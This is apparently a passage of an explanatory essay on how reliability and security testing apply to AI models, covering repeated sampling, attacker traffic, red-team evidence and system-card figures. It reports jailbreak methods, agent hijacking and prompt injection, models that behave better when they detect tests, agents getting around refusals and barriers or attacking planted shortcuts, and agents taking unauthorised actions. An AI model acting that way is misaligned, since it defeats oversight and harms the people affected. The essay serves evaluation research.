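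The researchers assumed that substances with one hazard statement made up 20% of use. When they allowed anything from 5% to 35%, the range for the voting system's failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that uncertainty about the models mattered more here than uncertainty about use. This conclusion depends on the interval, which they had to choose without usage records. Even with such records, the profile would be hard to build, because sorting requests by their number of hazard statements requires already knowing the answer.

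Running each substance ten times is the larger problem, because repeated runs on the same substance may not be independent. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that their 267 runs on nine substances are equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent demands. When they counted each substance once, the range for GPT-5-mini's failure probability grew from 0.05–3.6% to 0.4–34%, and the range for the voting system calculated from the three models grew from 3.6–6.2% to 4.8–41%. These wider ranges overlap so much that nobody can tell from them whether voting is better or worse than using the best model.

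### Multiplying a test failure rate by traffic

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that ordinary safety benchmarks run each prompt too few times to reveal occasional failures. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing therefore repeats each prompt many times. The main experiment used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk such as fraud and weapons. Four models answered each prompt up to 100 times, and another language model judged the answers.

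Broadwater multiplies each model's failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures the model would produce when deployed. For 100,000 queries, the predictions for two models depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
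| Either of these, or incoherent output | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures are answers without an explicit refusal. The judge was instructed to count these as failures even when they were safe, so the 19,504 failures may not all be harmful answers.

The multiplication is valid when the failure rate in the test equals the average failure rate over the queries users will send. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether queries are independent, although Broadwater says the multiplication assumes they are. Independence affects only how far the actual number may differ from the expected one. The test sample must have the same mix of prompts as real traffic, or be weighted to correct the difference. The model's settings must also match those in use, and the judge must count the same things as failures.

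The 90 prompts don't meet the first of these requirements. They come from a benchmark of risky requests, with equal numbers from each category, while most people ask a model about other things. If one query in 1,000 resembled these prompts, with the same mix of categories, 100,000 queries would include 100 of them, and Gemma would fail on about 20. The test doesn't measure how often Gemma would fail on the other 99,900. Broadwater states that the failure probabilities hold only for the profile tested, but readers could easily mistake a forecast per 100,000 queries for one about ordinary traffic. That forecast would be right if every query were of the tested kind and nobody were adapting prompts to make the model fail.

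Running each of 90 prompts 100 times also gives less information than 9,000 independent tests would. If each prompt either always or never failed, the 9,000 responses would be worth only 90 tests. Even if the prompts were a random sample of use, a 95% interval around 19.5% would then run from about 13% to 29%. If all the responses were independent, the interval would be less than two percentage points wide. The correct width is somewhere between these two, depending on how much the results vary within a prompt.

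For some tasks, a model's results vary little between repeated attempts. In a coding test by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 problems at the first attempt and only 49.4% within three attempts. If every attempt at every problem had succeeded independently with the same probability, three attempts would have solved 85%. The model consistently solved some problems and consistently failed others, so a tester estimating θ would have learned much more from new problems than from repeated attempts.

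Broadwater also reports that two models with nearly equal scores on a shallow test, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS, had very different failure rates after repeated sampling. Running the same prompts more often cannot raise the expected failure rate. The shallow test scores a safe answer 1, a missing refusal 0.5 and anything worse 0. On this scale, the labels from the repeated runs imply a score of 0.876 for Gemma on the same prompts and settings. Chance variation over three runs of 90 prompts is too small to explain the gap, so the two tests probably differed in something besides the number of runs.

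The comparison with industrial stress testing is also doubtful because, as with conventional software, a setting that sounds harsher need not produce more failures. Broadwater raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, to bring out hidden failures. In a preliminary study of Gemma, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main study, however, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8.

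Repeated sampling can still show that a model that refused a dangerous request once will sometimes comply, and it can estimate how often. It is close to an operational test for a service that receives the same prompt thousands of times, such as one that generates automated reports from a fixed template.

### Reliability for a stated group of users

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model and its users together, because people differ in their wording, mix of tasks and expectations. This goes further than the older point that one program has different failure probabilities under different profiles, since two groups who send identical requests may still disagree about which answers are acceptable. The people who judge the test should therefore represent the people who will use the service, or the tester should at least record how they differ.

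Zhao illustrates the argument with an invented customer-support service that answers billing questions. One demand is a complete conversation, which starts with the customer's first message and ends when the customer gets an answer, is referred to staff or abandons the session, or when the conversation reaches its length limit. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is resolved. The owner will accept the service only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of serious failure is below 2.5%. An estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9% would not support acceptance, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. If conversations are independent, 27 serious failures in 1,500 would give the same estimate but an upper bound just under 2.5%.

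Such a claim applies to one version of the service. The evidence may no longer be valid if the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, the provider's routing of requests, the customers or the judge change. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A service that changes every month therefore needs either frequent testing or a good argument that old results still apply.

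Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested all of it. Small groups of users may leave too few records for a separate profile, and privacy rules may prevent a developer from using the records that exist. Defining a group more narrowly makes the profile fit its members better but leaves less data to estimate it. In some cases the data will support only a wide bound or no claim at all.

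### Recorded conversations and models that detect tests

A developer with an existing service can avoid much of the guesswork by testing on recorded use. In its production evaluations, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the final reply and has a newer model write another. If the conversations are a random sample of traffic, the requests have their natural frequencies and wordings, and this is an operational test in which each reply is one demand. The procedure becomes a debug test if the developer instead picks conversations because an earlier model failed in them.

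Replaying conversations has limits because an older model wrote the earlier replies, and users might have responded differently to the new one. People may also use the released model for tasks that do not appear in the old traffic. Tasks in which the model sends emails or changes files are hard to replay because the model's actions alter what happens next.

Recorded traffic also reduces a problem that conventional programs rarely pose. A trained model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar benchmark question. Suppose a model fails on 5% of demands in ordinary use but on only 0.1% of those that it identifies as tests, and that it identifies 90% of tests. The failure rate in testing will then be

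0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about 0.6%. A tester who runs 10,000 tests will get a 95% interval of roughly 0.45% to 0.76%, while users meet failures at more than six times the upper limit. More tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

In terms of the earlier theory, this is an error in the profile. If every test contains some sign that real demands never contain, the distance D between the test profile and the operational profile is 1, and the bound θ ≤ θ′ + D holds for any value of θ. The two sets of demands could match perfectly in topic, language and difficulty and still differ in the feature that determines how the model behaves. Importance weighting cannot correct the error, because the tester has no examples without the sign.

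Real conversations contain few such signs, which is a strong reason to prefer them to invented scenarios. A replayed session can still contain some, such as an out-of-date calendar or a simulated tool that responds in unusual ways. Developers can check whether the failure rate holds after release by drawing a random sample of conversations and applying the same judge and definition of failure. If the rate is clearly higher than in the replayed sample, they still have to find out whether the difference comes from a change in the users or in the model.

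## When the inputs are chosen by an attacker

The users considered so far have not been trying to make the software fail, but attackers are. A thief looking for a way into a bank's system behaves much like a debug tester. She tries inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, varies the ones that come close, and keeps going until something works. If attackers send an important share of the demands, debug tests may resemble real use more closely than a random sample of ordinary requests does.

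The objection also casts doubt on the advice to concentrate on large failure regions. Suppose ordinary users hit a region once in a trillion demands. In the earlier models, a debug tester who spends a day on that region has wasted it, because those models only consider how often ordinary users would hit the region. An attacker who knows about the region can hit it on every attempt, so the day spent testing it may have been the most useful of the project.

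One response is to leave attackers out of reliability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that security work normally assumes an explicit threat model, a description of who might attack and what they can do, whereas researchers can study reliability in benign use. Zhao likewise holds that reliability claims complement security arguments but do not replace them. This division of labour is reasonable, but a public service receives ordinary requests and attacks through the same channel, and its owner still has to decide what a test result implies about both.

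### Effort as the measure of exposure

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) whether reliability theory could be extended to attacks. Security ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards built into a system, but a higher level did not guarantee that the system would resist attack better in operation. They likened a security breach to a failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and the attackers, together with normal operation, to the usage environment.

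Time is a poor measure of exposure here, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a deliberate breach. Littlewood and colleagues propose the attacker's effort instead, which may combine money, hours, skill, and practice on a different system. It can even cover a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size and not on how long anything has been running. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

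R(e) = P(E > e)

is the chance that the system withstands an attack costing e. To get from there to the chance of a breach this year, the owner must also know how much effort attackers will spend this year. Littlewood and colleagues keep the two apart because R(e) describes the system's resistance, while the spending depends on its surroundings. A system with a 90% chance of withstanding a $10,000 attack may face no such attack in a year, or it may face fifty.

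Littlewood and colleagues argue that a deliberate attack can be given a probability because the probability expresses somebody's incomplete knowledge. The owner may know the system's weaknesses but not which attacks will come, and the attacker doesn't know whether the attack she plans will work. They can therefore reasonably assign different probabilities to the same breach. The owner may also never notice some breaches.

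Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, is more sceptical about part of this. He assigns probabilities to untargeted attacks, in which criminals use a fixed set of tools against internet users in general. He thinks probabilities may not be meaningful for targeted attacks, in which the attacker adapts her methods to one system. The disagreement is partly about what a probability is for. An owner can always state a degree of belief about a targeted attack, but checking it requires frequencies from many similar attacks.

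Littlewood and colleagues call their proposal tentative and leave open the distribution of effort. In a follow-up, *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues described two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* uses data from intrusion experiments to suggest that an attack has a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks and an innovative phase, with little chance of success in the learning and innovative phases. The results of the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution, which simple reliability models assume, so these models may suit attackers who work through known techniques. However, the attackers in the experiments were undergraduates, and experts would be most likely to differ from them in the innovative phase.

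### Mixing ordinary use with attacks

If a share a of all demands are attack attempts, the failure probability is

θ = (1 − a)θ_ordinary + aθ_attack.

Suppose that ordinary demands fail once in 100,000, so θ_ordinary = 10⁻⁵, and that 30% of attack attempts succeed, so θ_attack = 0.3.

| Share of demands that are attacks | θ | Share of failures caused by attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0% |
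| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000103 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00004 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

When about one demand in 30,000 is an attack, attacks cause as many failures as all other demands combined. So the objection is right that a very small number of attackers can dominate the failure probability. At one attack in 10,000 demands, removing every ordinary failure would lower θ only from 0.00004 to 0.00003, while cutting the attackers' success rate from 30% to 3% would lower it to 0.000013.

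Ordinary operational testing is also a poor way to measure θ_attack. A random sample of 10,000 demands would contain one attack on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. A red team could estimate θ_attack to within about five percentage points with 300 attempts. This is stratified estimation with attacks as one of the strata, so the red team's attempts must have about the same mix of methods, skill and persistence as real attacks.

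Even a perfect red team doesn't observe a. If the owner knows only that a lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, θ could be anywhere from 0.00004 to 75 times that, and further red-teaming will not narrow the range. The owner has to estimate a from real traffic, which is hard because a competent attacker tries to look like an ordinary user.

### Whether testers choose what attackers choose

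Records of attacks on conventional software give some idea of how closely failure-seeking tests resemble real attacks. Allodi cites measurements from a million internet users in which the top 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of attacks for most types of software. Other studies he cites found that attackers exploit about 15% of disclosed vulnerabilities.

Attackers seem to choose partly on price. Allodi infiltrated a Russian market where criminals trade exploits, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds of finding large-scale attacks on that vulnerability halved. When market activity around it doubled, so did the odds. A tester who looks for any weakness that works has no reason to favor vulnerabilities whose exploits are cheap or actively traded.

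*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using records from the security company VulnCheck. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities found with AI were therefore not noticeably more likely to be exploited than vulnerabilities in general.

The comparison is rough. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly recorded as exploited, including old ones, divided by the number published in the same half-year, so it isn't quite the same kind of percentage. Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years late, and a defender who finds a vulnerability may get it fixed before anyone can use it. Both figures will probably rise for the vulnerabilities concerned, but they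 would have to rise a great deal before attackers were using most of what a search finds.

This weakens the objection considerably. Attackers and debug testers both look for failures, but they may look for different ones, and attackers repeat a few of them very often. If a red team finds 100 weaknesses and real attackers use two, the red team's average success rate over all 100 would be a good estimate of θ_attack only by luck. Debug and operational testing therefore still differ for attack traffic, where the relevant profile is how often attackers use each input.

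### A profile that can change overnight

An attacker's profile is also less stable than an ordinary one. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on vulnerabilities not yet publicly disclosed. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Fifteen had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

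The size of that increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Only a very large difference between the two measures could explain a 100,000-fold increase, but the switch from one to the other may account for part of the smallest increases.

Such a shift can make a reliability estimate badly wrong even though the program hasn't changed. Suppose an attack that always works makes up one demand in ten million, and other demands fail once in 100,000. θ is then about 0.00001. If someone publishes the attack and its share rises to one demand in 1,000, θ becomes about 0.001, a hundred times higher. The bound on profile error allows for this jump, since the old and new profiles differ by about 0.001, but a tester who had measured the old profile would have no reason to expect it.

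Not every publication has this effect so quickly. In Garrity's records for the first half of 2026, 23% of the newly exploited vulnerabilities showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication, but the median delay from publication to recorded exploitation was 80 days. Allodi reports that attackers may keep using an exploit at scale for two or three years before replacing it. An estimate for untargeted attacks might therefore stay roughly valid for months. These records concern conventional software, where someone must turn a vulnerability into working code. An attack on a language model may only require copying a paragraph, so it could plausibly spread faster.

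Repairs also change the profile. In the earlier models, fixing a failure region lowers θ by exactly that region's failure rate. Suppose that attackers divide their attempts equally between two methods, each of which works 30% of the time. If engineers block one method and attackers keep using it for half their attempts, θ_attack falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If they all switch to the other method, it stays at 0.3. Littlewood and colleagues argue that attackers abandon exhausted lines of attack and invent new ones neither they nor the owner had imagined, and conclude that security never has the fixed operational profile assumed in reliability theory. They also note that an invented attack looks to the owner much like an ordinary input that nobody anticipated, so the difference may be one of degree.

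### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. A system that resists 99% of individual attempts may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

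Real attempts are seldom independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Someone guessing one of 10,000 possible passwords will not try the same one twice. Her chance of success is 50% after 5,000 guesses, compared with 39% from the formula, and 100% after 10,000, compared with 63%. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a system contains some flaw, and every attempt succeeds if it does and fails if it doesn't. From the owner's point of view, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, and so do 100 attempts together. In general, if each of k attempts has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success can lie anywhere from p to kp (or 1, if kp is larger). For p = 0.01 and k = 100, the range is 1% to 100%.

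Littlewood and colleagues describe the behaviour behind these departures. Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas early, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed, but they also learn from failure, which has the opposite effect. The two effects might roughly cancel, but nobody knew whether they did. Different attackers may be choosing from the same short list of ideas, in which case a hundred of them add much less than a hundred independent attackers would. Once one attempt has succeeded, many more breaches may follow with hardly any effort.

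### Three claims about a failure

A report on security testing needs different evidence depending on whether it claims that a failure exists, that a given class of attacker can find it, or that it occurs at a stated rate.

One reproduced failure is enough to show that a failure exists, however the tester found it, so debug testing is the natural method for this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the weight of such a finding as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a failure the model cannot produce. If ε is 0.01, the finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the failure by 100. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model cannot produce the failure, since some other procedure might still succeed.

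A claim about a class of attacker must specify what its members know, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. The simplest test treats one attacker's whole campaign as a single demand, which removes the need to assume that the attempts within it are independent. If 60 people drawn at random from the class each spend a week attacking the system and none succeeds, the usual bound gives 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the class would succeed in a week. This is an operational test with attackers as the population. Littlewood and colleagues proposed experiments with "tame" attackers for a similar purpose. Real red teams are rarely random samples of any class, so in practice they can show that people like them succeeded, but not how many others would.

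A failed campaign by a strong red team can still be good evidence that a model's risk is acceptable. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign produces harmful output with probability 0.9 if the risk is elevated and 0.1 if it is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.85, it would divide them by only 1.5, because such a campaign usually succeeds against acceptable models too. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration. Measuring these probabilities for a real red team would require models already known to be safe or unsafe in the relevant way, and measuring testability raises the same problem.

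Estimating a failure rate requires operational evidence, either a random sample of real demands that includes attacks or separate estimates of a, θ_ordinary and θ_attack. The estimate also needs a date, because the attackers' profile may have changed since then.

A worst-case guarantee means that no permitted input makes the system fail, whoever chooses it. Testing could give this guarantee only by covering every possible input and state, which is infeasible for most programs. Operational testing limits the total probability of the failing inputs under one profile, but an attacker can use a single failing input whose probability under that profile is practically zero. Debug testing that finds no failures does not rule out failures on inputs the testers did not try. A proof can cover every input and state at once, but only for the attacks described in its threat model. Littlewood and colleagues,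 who include blackmailing the staff in their list of attacks, doubt that anyone can list all possible attacks beforehand, even in principle.

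## Red-team reports on AI models: what each kind of result supports

When developers release an AI model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also publish test results. A typical report includes individual failures, attack success rates, tests in which nothing went wrong, and fixes for earlier problems. These results support different conclusions about whether a failure exists, how often users will encounter it, and whether the model has improved.

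### A failure found

One reproduced failure disproves any claim that the model never fails in that way, no matter how many earlier tests the model passed. Red teams are particularly good at finding such failures because they can try combinations that ordinary users almost never send.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have used this combination to control the computer systems the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on other websites. Testing a random sample of ordinary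 sessions would almost certainly have missed it.

The 50% is the success rate of an attack that somebody has already built. How often it would have affected users also depends on how many attackers would have found the same combination, which the test did not measure. Some existence findings don't include a rate. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", which is about as much as one incident can support.

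Even a 100% success rate can be mainly evidence that an attack is possible. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The runs are good evidence of what these models can do on that network, but they tested only one network. Nobody was defending it, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

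### Attack success rates

An attack success rate looks more like a measurement, and developers often use it to claim that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), gives two conditions that are together sufficient to justify such a comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

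To define the rate they are estimating, testers have to specify what counts as a successful attack, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and what information and resources attackers have. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. It describes attacks as an operational profile describes ordinary use. Many studies never state one, so readers cannot tell what the reported rate estimates.

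One of their examples compares two ways to jailbreak a model, that is, to make it answer requests it should refuse. An earlier study had reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a rival called GCG. GCG adds a string of characters to the request and refines that string over 500 steps, after which the study took a single response to each request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The study took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful.

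The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 0.31 is the share for which one particular response was harmful. If every response to a request had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The comparison fails the first condition, so it doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. The 0.89 may still be more relevant to an attacker who can automatically generate hundreds of responses and recognise a useful one.

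Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment to see what caused the high rate. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all the settings. With 49 responses, it rose as the settings made the output more random. Both can be true because a 20% average for single attempts can arise in different ways. If 20% of requests always succeed and the others never do, 49 attempts succeed on 20% of requests. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, 49 attempts succeed on practically all of them.

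They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the model set to give very random responses. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. In the study that supplied these requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an 88% success rate on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable either, but they suggest that much of that method's success came from repeated attempts rather than from its design.

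The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of measurement validity. They were supposed to ask for things that AI companies prohibit, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence of weak safeguards.

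Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each model. It can report 46% for one and 60% for the other if it misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second. The earlier correction for an imperfect judge therefore needs separate error rates for each model.

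If two tests use the same attacks, number of attempts and judging standards, a lower rate of successful attacks is good evidence that a model resists those attacks better. That rate doesn't estimate how often users will encounter a failure. Kaur compared two standard sets of red-team prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

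### No failure found

By the 3/n rule, a clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the kind of input tested. Kaur asks how far such a result should change someone's belief that a model is unsafe. She works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that might benefit from her argument for skilled red teams over standard sets of prompts, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

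Suppose an unsafe model would produce harm at rate p₁ and an acceptable one at the lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result for the unsafe model divided by its probability for the acceptable one. For n clean, independent tests, it is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts, no harmful responses, p₁ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.0005, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the model was unsafe should lower it only to about 44%. One harmful response in the 520 would make Λ 1.54 and raise the belief from 50% to about 61%.

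The clean result is weak evidence partly because the two rates differ only by a factor of two. But even if the acceptable model never produced harm, Λ would be 0.59, because an unsafe model with a rate of 0.001 has a 59% chance of passing 520 tests. The same number of prompts provides much stronger evidence about common failures. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, Λ is 0.073, so a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nearly 14. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

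How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing, the evidence must reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least 100 to justify release. With p₀ at half of p₁, this takes 915 clean prompts when p₁ is 0.01 and 92,097 when it is 0.0001.

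A red-team campaign can provide more evidence than the 520-prompt test with far fewer trials. In Kaur's earlier example, where a campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unsafe model and 0.1 against an acceptable one, a failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The 520-prompt test provides 0.38 bits, and at the same rates a developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one failed campaign. But if a campaign is equally likely to succeed against unsafe and acceptable models, its failure provides no evidence, however high that probability is. A red team's failure is therefore not necessarily reassuring, even if the team has broken nearly every other model it tried.

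To measure the higher rate, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the problem. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

These calculations also assume independent trials, which is doubtful for both prompts and campaigns. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, so a model that resists one will probably resist the others. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and Λ would rise from 0.77 to about 0.87. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate.

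Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, which allows for dependence between the attempts within it. But she treats repeated campaigns as independent if they have different operators or random seeds and share no information. If a campaign finds nothing with probability 0.9 when the model is safe and 0.1 when it is unsafe, five independent campaigns that find nothing would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 59,049. Suppose instead that each campaign misses one unsafe model in ten because that model has a kind of flaw the red team's methods can never find. All five campaigns would then miss it, so an unsafe model would pass them all with probability 0.1 instead of 0.00001. A clean record could never divide the odds by more than ten, however many times the team repeated the campaign.

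Real red teams probably fall somewhere between these cases. They read the same papers and often use the same tools, so changing who runs the tests does not remove every shared blind spot. A second team with different methods may provide more evidence than the first team repeating its tests several times.

A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. If an unsafe model behaves well in half of the campaigns because it detects them, the campaign's success rate against it falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the evidence from a clean result falls from 3.17 bits to 0.71. A positive control that does not recognise tests would not reveal this drop.

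Reports often omit the data readers need to check independence. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers took five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one was enough to count against a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harm with exact counts of both failures and trials.

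### Failures found and then fixed

In the 1998 models, a fix removes a whole failure region. A developer who trains a model on the prompts a red team found, or blocks them with a filter, may remove much less. Suppose a harmful request works in 1,000 different wordings and the red team finds 20 of them. If the developer blocks only those 20, a retest on them will show no failures, although the other 980 still work.

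Retesting only the prompts that worked can suggest an improvement when the developer has changed nothing. Suppose each of 200 prompts has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response. A red team that tries each prompt once will record about 20 harmful responses. If the team repeats those 20 prompts on the same model, about 18 will seem safe. Retesting the old version alongside the new one would reveal the mistake.

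A similar bias affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a jailbreak test that uses prompts from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra resisted a high proportion of the prompts, and earlier models did worse. But such attackers will tend to find weaknesses particular to the older models, so a new model with different weaknesses could score better without being more robust overall. OpenAI says it expected the older models' lower scores and that those scores do not represent real traffic.

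Testers can get better evidence that a fix covers a family of wordings by defining the family in advance and drawing random examples that the developer did not use in training. If none of 50 such examples produces harm, the testers can be 95% confident that less than 6% of the family still does. Deciding what belongs to the family is difficult, because testers cannot be sure from the text alone whether a translation or role-play version of a request works for the same reason as the original.

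Testers can also generate prompts with attackers that were not used in training. OpenAI did this for half of the prompts in its jailbreak test. If the model resists both halves equally well, its resistance probably generalises beyond the attacks used in training.

OpenAI's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent, suggest that the source of the attacks affects the result. The failure rate on attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI also used a GPT-Red approach in training. On 1,810 attacks selected by an outside company, Gray Swan, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

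The improvement was about eighteenfold on OpenAI's attacks but only threefold on Gray Swan's. The tests used different numbers of attempts, which makes a direct comparison unfair but doesn't seem to explain the gap. If OpenAI's attacks were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time against Sol and 3% of the time against Astra, still a fourteenfold improvement. Part of Astra's extra resistance may therefore be specific to the attacks it trained on, though Gray Swan's attacks may have been harder to resist. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the threefold figure is a fair comparison only if Sol's were on too.

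The effort needed to find another failure is also a useful measure. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time red teams at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This was a roughly 40-fold increase, although AISI could still bypass the protections of every system it tested. The extra hours could stop many casual attackers, but they give little protection once someone publishes a working method.

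Sometimes nobody outside the company can confirm a fix. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept them from checking OpenAI's patch. The jailbreak was good evidence that the safeguards had failed, but AISI had no evidence of its own that the patch worked.

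A fix can also make a model refuse reasonable requests, so testers need a sample of ordinary demands as well as the repaired attacks.

### Reading the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and revised parts of it later that month. It contains several comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Undesired result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer refuses a command | The model tries to get around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
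| The model meets a warning or access barrier | It looks for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard cyber tasks with a planted shortcut | It attacks the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | It receives a flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The figures in the first three rows are for the models' maximum reasoning effort. These tests deliberately create situations in which a model might misbehave, so their rates do not estimate how often users will see misbehaviour. OpenAI gives similar warnings about many of its other tests and says the error rates on its hardest safety conversations are not representative of average traffic. Those conversations came from real use, but OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

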